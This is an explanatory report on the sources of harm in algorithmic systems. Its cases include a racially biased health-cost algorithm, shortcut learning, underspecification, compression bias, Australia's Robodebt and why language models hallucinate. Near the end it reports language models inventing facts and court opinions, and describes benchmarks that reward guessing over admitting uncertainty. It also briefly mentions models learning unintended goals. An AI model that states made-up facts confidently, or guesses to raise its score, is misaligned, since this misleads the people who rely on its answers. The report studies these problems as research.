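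The program's maker then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the maker kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The cost still in the index may explain part of the remaining 16%, though this test can't confirm that.

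Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients they and the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

### What followed

New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group the day after publication. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they told the company to show that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues kept working with the algorithm's maker, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

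Optum's public reply raises a harder problem: the formula measures distance from whatever f the investigator chooses, and someone has to defend that choice separately. NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm* quotes the company's statement that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". If cost is what a health system cares about, then g and f are the same and the target term is zero.

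The program's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, which is a good reason to choose a target other than total cost. Even a buyer who wanted savings had reason to choose differently, because care management mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises some other costs, such as primary care. Avoidable cost would have suited that buyer better, and it produced a top group that was 21.0% Black. Still, Optum's choice was not unusual. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used programs by how accurately they predicted cost. This gave companies an incentive that the formula doesn't include, because a company that chose another target risked looking worse in its own industry's comparison.

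Milliman (2020), a rival vendor, looked for the same fault in two of its own models for Medicare patients. It applied the "sicker at the same score" definition and found no indication of racial bias. These models use diagnoses, which may well make them less vulnerable, but a vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the cost case to test whether a small audit could have caught the bad target. It compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as candidate targets, using 1,024 patients (3% of the available data) with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It concluded that a sample this small is enough to identify the least biased of the three. That would make an audit cheap, provided somebody has already recorded a better outcome to compare.

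### How a business aim becomes a target

In the formula, "the designer" specifies g as a single function. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) shows that the process can be very different in a company. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. All names in the study are pseudonyms.

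A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to stop dealers from cancelling, so they asked the data science team to improve the quality of the leads. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some pointed to salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, so the task became matching leads to dealers.

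But few dealers shared their approval decisions, so there wasn't enough data to learn from. Credit scores were the next candidate. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because the law barred it from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The ranges from different suppliers overlapped. Then the business analysts mentioned that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get financing, and the task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call the result "a chain of proxies", in which credit score stands in for the dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality.

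When the aim was matching, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. After the switch to a cut-off, a person with a score below 500 might never reach one, even if some dealers had financed such people before. But Passi and Barocas don't think matching was clearly fairer. It would have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers already had, while the cut-off might have led them to consider people they usually turned away. Nobody on the project discussed any of this explicitly. The choice depended on which data the team had, what more data would cost, and what a model could predict. The best model did barely better than chance on the leads near the cut-off, and the company halted the project.

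An investigator could extend the formula to such a chain by giving each link its own term, so that the step from dealers' decisions to credit scores is measured separately. The start of the chain poses a harder problem. Passi and Barocas argue that the team's definitions created lead quality rather than measuring a fixed quantity that already existed. If they're right, CarCorp had no f against which to measure the rest of the chain.

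CarCorp's failed project is a single case, but later interviews suggest that the pattern is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they had built their targets. The data scientists made do with the data they had and weighed five things: whether the target captured the concept, whether it was simple, whether a model could predict it, whether it would carry over to other settings, and how much time and money it would take. Only the first concerns the distance between g and f. When a target failed on one criterion, they often swapped it for another target, as CarCorp's team did, or combined several outcomes into one, as in the hospital program's repair.

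### Faults that share a term

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, offer a finer division. They describe a medical researcher whose program misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the program improves. A colleague's hiring program rates women too low, so he adds more records of women too. His program doesn't improve, because the labels in the new records, like those in the old ones, are ratings by people who marked women down. In the formula's terms, the first problem came from training and the second from the target.

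They list seven sources of harm. The right-hand column below is an attempt to place each one in the formula.

| Source | What goes wrong | Place in the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical | Accurate data describe an unjust world | Mostly the existing gap |
| Measurement | A label or feature is a poor stand-in, or a poorer one for some groups | Target term for labels, input term for features |
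| Representation | The data include too few of some people | Training term |
| Aggregation | One model covers groups that need different ones | Training term |
| Learning | Training improves one thing, such as overall accuracy, at some groups' expense | Training term |
| Evaluation | The test data don't resemble the people the system will serve | None |
| Deployment | People use the output for something it wasn't built for | None |

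The training term includes representation, aggregation and learning bias, but each needs a different fix. More data from the missing group helps with representation but may not help with aggregation. Suresh and Guttag cite research on the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which general language tools misread local song lyrics as threats, and people from the community had to interpret the posts. Learning bias can come from a choice that looks unrelated to fairness. For instance, engineers sometimes train a model so that it can't reveal details of individual records, which reduces the influence of the groups with the fewest records.

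Learning bias also blurs the line between method and goal. The training objective, such as minimising the average error over all patients, is one of the goals, but the formula's training term combines its effects with those of the technique. A large training term therefore does not prove that the technique is at fault.

The target term also combines two causes. The builders chose to rely on cost, but they didn't create the $1,801 difference. Cost understated Black patients' needs long before the program existed because of how those patients fared in the health system. The formula assigns the whole effect to the choice of target, which is sensible for deciding what to repair but less so for deciding whom to blame.

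The formula leaves out evaluation and deployment bias because it covers nothing after the score is produced. For example, courts have used tools built to predict reoffending to help decide how long sentences should be. An investigator could find every term of the formula acceptable for such a tool and still miss the harm caused by using it in sentencing.

### Where the numbers can mislead

The formula requires f, which usually nobody has measured. Police records contain arrests, not crimes, and an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked. Even Obermeyer and colleagues, who had detailed health records, had to use chronic conditions and test results as proxies for need. In practice, the target term often compares one proxy with another that the investigator trusts more. The two must also be on the same scale, since subtracting illnesses from dollars is meaningless,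 and the choice of scale affects the size of the term. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) suggests collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people or, if that is impossible, simulating it under a range of assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds.

The size of each term also depends on the order of the steps. Kleinberg and colleagues change the outcome first and the inputs second, but the algebra works in either order. Suppose the invented clinic's builders keep true need as the target and restrict the inputs first. The inputs are mostly records of past treatment, which contain little evidence of untreated illness, so the best estimate of need shows a gap of −4 instead of −10. Restricting the inputs therefore adds 6 points. Switching the target from need to cost then moves the gap from −4 to +1, adding 5. Both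 orders add 11 points in total, but in this one the target contributes 5 instead of 12, and the inputs contribute 6 instead of −1. An investigator could average the two orders, giving 8.5 for the target and 2.5 for the inputs, but this would only be a convention.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show why the two effects depend on each other. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, that person will probably also commit fewer offences in future. But the same person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the inputs therefore makes a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. More generally, the researchers prove for a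 broad class of models that builders should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse.

They found the same effect in the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which imitate the originals. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. However many places the program had, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that couldn't change its target could therefore have reduced the harm by changing its inputs. This weakens any claim that a fixed share of the harm comes from the target.

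The retraining experiment avoids part of this difficulty because it measures something narrower. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target and kept the real inputs and training process, so their result shows what a builder could gain by doing the same. The formula's target term describes an imaginary program with complete information about everyone, so the experiment is more useful for choosing a repair.

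Finally, D compares averages, which can agree even when individual scores are badly wrong. If cost overstates need by 20 points for half of each group and understates it by 20 for the other half, the target term is zero even though every patient has the wrong score. Terms of opposite sign can also cancel, so that a biased target and biased inputs together produce no gap. And a program that helps only the top 3% depends on who has the highest scores, and average scores are a poor guide to that. The hospital's Black patients scored two percentiles higher on average than its White patients.

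## Testing whether the fault belongs to one method or to AI in general

Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the hospital program using the same method but a different target. The reverse comparison keeps the goal and changes the method. If the fault disappears, it belonged to the old method. If it stays, the cause may be the data, the training objective or something the two methods share, and only the last of these could point towards AI in general. The new method also has to do the job about as well as the old one, because a program can avoid wrong answers simply by refusing every question.

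An assessor learns more from comparing methods that differ widely. Neural networks from rival companies share most of their technique, so a fault in all of them is weak evidence about AI as a whole. A better comparison also includes a hand-written rule or a clerk with a calculator.

### Perceptrons and the exclusive-or

In *Perceptrons* (1969), the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied the single-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved that it cannot do some easy tasks, whatever its weights. The smallest is *exclusive-or*, which means answering 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

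Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, their weights w₁ and w₂, and the constant b. The task sets four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Because b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so it is also above zero, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more training data would not help.

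A second layer removes the limit. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero, meaning that at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero, meaning that both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output and 0.5 from the first unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | At least one? | Both? | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
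| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hypothetical bank's regression, with its fixed penalty for gaps, has a related weakness.

Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could compute exclusive-or, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the hidden units. They guessed that work on deeper networks would prove sterile, though they called the question an important one to settle. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers and adjusts every weight. The guess about this whole family of methods was wrong, although the 1969 proof, which covers only one method, is still correct.

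### Dreyfus and hand-written rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time mostly followed explicit rules that people had written. Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist of such rules. People at a party know how close to stand without being able to explain how they know. Any rule about distance would need further rules about when it applies, and so on without end.

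Image recognition is a fair test because the goal stayed the same while the method changed. Programmers never managed to write adequate rules for telling cats from dogs, but neural networks learned to do it from labelled photographs. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about hand-written rules, and readers who applied his argument to AI in general were wrong. However, the older method did better at chess than Dreyfus expected. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using very fast search and an evaluation of positions that people had largely built by hand.

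Dreyfus also held that intelligence requires a body and human needs. This claim is about AI in general, because it would apply to any computer that lacks them, whatever method it runs. Language models have no bodies, yet they now do much of the reading and reasoning that he argued such computers could not do.

### Marcus's ten limits after eight years

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Dreyfus's survey with *Deep Learning*, a paper from January 2018 in which the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of neural networks with many layers. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", and Marcus granted that nothing is wrong with the underlying mathematics. He wanted engineers to use deep learning as one tool among several.

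The main complaint was that these networks fail outside the range of their training examples. In 1997 Marcus had trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary digits, from input to output. The training set contained only even numbers. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, so that 15 came out as 14. Adding hidden units or layers didn't help. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so training never adjusts the weights leading from that input, and it pushes the matching output toward 0. This fault, too, belonged to a particular design, because a one-line program that copies its input would copy odd numbers correctly, and so would a network that applied the same learned operation to every digit.

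The right-hand column below is a judgement on how each limit stands now.

| Limit in Marcus's list | Standing at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Needs huge amounts of data | Half fallen |
| Learns superficially and transfers badly | Much reduced |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Fallen in practice |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Fallen in practice |
| Is not transparent enough | Remains |
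| Doesn't combine well with prior knowledge | Largely fallen |
| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Disputed |
| Presumes a stable world | Remains in part |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Remains |
| Is hard to engineer with | Remains |

On data, Marcus gave the example of a "schmister", a sister over 10 and under 21. People can use the word after hearing one definition, but deep learning at the time could not learn from definitions. A current language model can do this too, although its original training still takes enormous quantities of text.

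Mathematics gives the strongest evidence on hierarchy and inference, because a long proof nests arguments inside other arguments and one bad step ruins it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from the autumn of 2026, AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Computers checked both. Marcus deserves some credit here, since a proof checker applies fixed logical rules and is the kind of tool he wanted to use alongside deep learning in his 2018 paper. But the models that found the arguments are still deep neural networks. If "deep learning" means any such network, these were limits of the versions that existed in 2018, not of the method itself.

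### Easy questions that models still miss

Several of the remaining limits concern reliability, which Kelly and colleagues set out to measure. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one leading model got it wrong during development and at least three of four people answered it correctly. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. They checked only the originals with people, but gave every question six times to each of 18 models.

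The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. A stricter score measures how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict score, because small error rates compound over 16 answers. The models usually had the ability to solve the problems, since nearly every model solved at least one question in nearly every family, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants.

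Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted objects, often by one. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

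Errors in reading images are unlikely to be a fault of AI in general, because they fell sharply between versions of the same company's model. On the visual questions, the strict score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the error rates would probably be lower on everyday requests.

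### Equal scores in training, different behaviour in use

Some faults remain even when people choose a sensible objective and the trained model meets it. One cause is *underspecification*, where many different models fit the training data and objective equally well and the training process provides no basis for choosing among them.

The simplest example is a standard epidemic model used in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. If it is 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well,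 but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same objective. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers training starts from. They tested all 50 on both ordinary and altered photographs.

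| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the altered images. Ten versions of a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease, each with a different seed, also agreed closely on the usual test but diverged on scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

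Social bias can depend on the seed too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and checked whether the versions linked professions with men or women. All 100 did about equally well at the task, but the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Retraining a model with new random seeds is a useful check when investigating a harm. If every copy has the fault, it probably comes from the data, the objective or the design. If only some copies have it, the training setup didn't determine whether the fault would appear, and the builders could have looked for a better copy by testing for the harm before release.

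The epidemic example also shows that underspecification can occur without deep learning, because a textbook equation with two unknowns can produce it. Any method that learns only from data will face this problem when several rules fit the data. People can often fix it by adding information from elsewhere, such as clinical records of how long patients stay infectious.

### Accidental cues

A model can also succeed in training by relying on something its builders didn't intend it to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a *shortcut*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes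 around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than appearance.

Their network connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not take this shortcut. This comparison changes only the method and keeps the pictures and the objective the same. But the new method might still find another shortcut, such as counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Moving and resizing the shapes in the training pictures would prevent both shortcuts for any method.

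Changing the network is less promising in one well-known medical case. A program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays worked well at the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed on the patient, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Any method that processes the whole scan has access to the token, so the repair has to come from the data, for example by covering the token, or from testing at hospitals that supplied no training data.

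Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls. Rats see colour poorly, and these were smelling the paint. The researchers also compare shortcuts to passing a multiple-choice exam by memorising the chapter. If rats and students do this, the fault is hardly unique to AI, and it may affect anything that learns from examples and faces a narrow test.

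Larger models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question or accept a false premise. This happened in 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected. For example, a model gave the standard solution to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the detail on which that solution depends.

### What compression does to rare groups

Many engineers believe that a biased model only reflects its data. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls this belief "surprisingly sticky" and argues that choices about the model can add harm of their own. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises why Hooker doubts that better data will be enough. To fix a bias through data, builders must know in advance which sensitive characteristics matter and have complete, reliable labels for them, but such labels are rare. Design choices are easier to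 change. Hooker discusses choices that affect accuracy for groups with few records, including how long engineers train a model.

An earlier experiment on compression shows how this can happen. Companies compress models so that the models run on phones or cost less to operate. *Pruning* deletes the weights that matter least, and *quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%.

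The small change in the average hid larger changes within groups. The network's rate of wrongly labeling people blond rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, relative to each group's starting rate. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves average performance by giving up performance on rare cases.

Their own table makes the picture less simple. The next figures apply the relative changes they report to the starting rates.

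| Error | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called blond but not blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond but not recognised as blond | 62.65% → 67.9% | 19.09% → 26.8% |

The 49.54% rise for men is less than half a percentage point, and women still had the higher rate of this error afterwards. Compression raised the rate of the other error more for women (7.7 points) than for men (5.3 points). The experiment establishes that changing the method, while keeping the same data and objective, can shift errors between groups with little change in the headline figure. It gives weaker support to the claim that the rarest group is always hurt most.

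Later studies of language models support both parts of that reading. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models. On the paper's main test of factual knowledge, the compressed models usually retained a larger share of their knowledge about obscure subjects than about famous ones, the reverse of what Hooker's celebrity results would suggest. But average scores again hid substantial changes. With one form of quantization, a model's preference for gender stereotypes rose by about 6 points in examples about men and fell by about 4 in examples about women, leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

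The result also depends on the test. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stronger quantization reduced the share of unbiased answers in the text written by every model tested, but the effect was below 2% in tests of the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) changes the compression method itself to account for bias as it compresses the weights. This gave a significantly better balance between fairness and performance than the standard methods, so at least part of the added bias comes from particular compression methods.

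### When the objective leaves the harm out

Sometimes the same fault appears even when the method changes. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exam scores. They used three standard methods that work very differently: a linear regression, a neural network, and a random forest, which averages many small decision trees. All three predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women.

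The shared objective was to minimize the average squared error, which does not distinguish between men and women. The gap probably arose because women later earned better grades than men with the same exam scores. If so, a method given only the scores will predict a grade between the men's average and the women's, and the better it minimizes error, the more reliably it will do this.

Thomas and colleagues changed what they asked for. A standard algorithm searches for the solution with the best score. Theirs must also satisfy a condition:

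Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures the harm, with any value above zero being unacceptable. The user chooses both g and δ, where δ is the largest acceptable probability of a harmful solution. For the students, g was above zero if the average errors for men and women differed by more than 0.05 grade points, and δ was about 5%. Both versions of the constrained algorithm kept the gap within that limit. The fault had appeared with three methods and disappeared when the researchers added the missing requirement, so by the test used here it lay in the objective.

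Their other experiment shows that penalising a harm in the objective may not be enough to prevent it. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, algorithms adjusted the rule for how much insulin a patient should inject before meals. The standard algorithm's objective penalised dangerously low blood sugar, but the algorithm still often proposed rules that made it more common, because it acted on its best estimate from limited data even when that estimate was unreliable. The constrained algorithm changed the rule only when the data gave enough confidence that the change was safe. In 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common, but it typically needed three to six months of data before it could improve the rule. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not protect anyone from a harm the user never thought of.

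### False debts without machine learning

No part of Australia's Robodebt scheme learned from data, though it often appears in lists of AI failures. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The tax office held only yearly or part-yearly totals from employers, so the scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings.

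Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme divides her A$26,000 total for the year by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. The government then concludes that she hid A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, and demands repayment. She has to find old payslips to prove she doesn't owe the money.

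In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The scheme had raised false or unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people, and a royal commission reported in 2023 that it had been neither fair nor legal.

Clerks doing the same division by hand would have produced the same false debts, and officials had used averaging before the scheme, with more checking by staff. A neural network that estimated fortnightly income from yearly totals might have guessed better, but its estimate still would not have proved a debt. The fault lay in using an average as a proxy for actual earnings, and in the goal of saving money, which gave officials little reason to question that proxy. It would have remained under any technique that kept the rule. But automation made the harm much larger by increasing the department's reviews from about 20,000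 a year to about 20,000 a week and removing most of the staff who might have noticed the errors.

### Faults that every present method shares

In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same variant, giving wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries. The other three variants caused only 11 failures in total. This pattern is weak evidence of a fault in AI in general, because the 18 models come from three companies that use broadly similar networks and training, so they amount to far fewer than 18 independent tests. Language models also still invent facts and sometimes learn a different goal from the one people intended, but agreement between today's systems is equally weak evidence that those faults belong to AI in general.

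Someone who applied the test to trainable neural networks in 1969 would have found that all of them failed at exclusive-or. They would have been wrong to conclude that neural networks can't do it, because a method that worked was found later. Showing that a fault belongs to every possible method requires an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet. The argument from underspecification comes closest. If two rules fit the data equally well, no learner can choose between them from the data alone, though people can still supply more data or better assumptions.

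A vendor can also use this gap in the evidence as an excuse, claiming that some future method will remove any fault. But under the thesis, only methods that people could realistically adopt count, so a hospital choosing a program to read X-rays has to compare each candidate with the other programs it could buy this year and with its own radiologists.

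## False statements by language models: the technique or the way they are graded

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The court opinions that ChatGPT invented for Roberto Mata's lawyers were the same kind of hallucination.

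The paper gives two causes of false statements. Fitting a model to text produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Also, most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score. If the first cause dominates, engineers would need to fix the problem, but if the second does, the people who write the tests and publish the rankings would.

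### Errors from accurate text

The first half of the argument is about *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. Kalai and colleagues assume that all the training text is true and compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so an examiner can use it to take the quiz. The examiner marks a statement "valid" if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and "invalid" otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, the theorem is:

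error rate in the model's own writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ

The factor of 2 holds for both kinds of quiz mistake:

- *A falsehood marked valid.* Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz. If the examiner marks it valid, the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
- *A truth marked invalid.* Suppose these truths make up a share m of the source text, and so m/2 of the quiz. A model that matches the source in this respect also devotes a share m of its output to statements below the cut-off. Each has a probability of at most 1/E, so true ones can fill at most V/E of that share. Falsehoods fill the rest.

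The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model and the source. It is the difference between the share of the source text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might spread its answers evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The examiner therefore marks every date invalid, including the true one, and gets half the quiz wrong. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

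Alan Turing found that the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may reproduce the once-seen birthdays correctly, but they indicate how many other birthdays it never saw. The exact bound subtracts a few corrections, which come to about two percentage points for 100 million training examples. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

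A model with a large δ could avoid the errors the theorem predicts. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. But pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text it sees, and whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce that penalty. Training therefore pushes δ towards zero, which leads to errors.

In this report's terms, the fault lies in the training objective and in gaps in the data. The proof doesn't depend on neural networks or next-word prediction, so a different technique with the same objective and the same text would have the same problem. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the text wouldn't remove the problem, since the proof also covers text that includes them.

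Other false statements come from the technique. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems in steps, spelled the word out and got 1. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the method was at fault. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, especially when it reasons.

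### What the tests reward

Companies train base models further before people use them, partly to stop them making things up, so the theorem can't explain why finished chatbots still do it. The second half of the argument is that developers choose among models by their test scores, and the tests favour guessing.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is more than "I don't know" earns when p is above L/(1 + L).

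| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

With no penalty, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is better than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the later version.)

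Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6 out of 10, while one that doesn't help gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" may well score less than a partly invented answer.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments. In one, two OpenAI models received the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first as written and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

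| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When neither model was told to guess, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini ranked higher once both had to guess. It also seems to have been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, because when told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only 6 more right.

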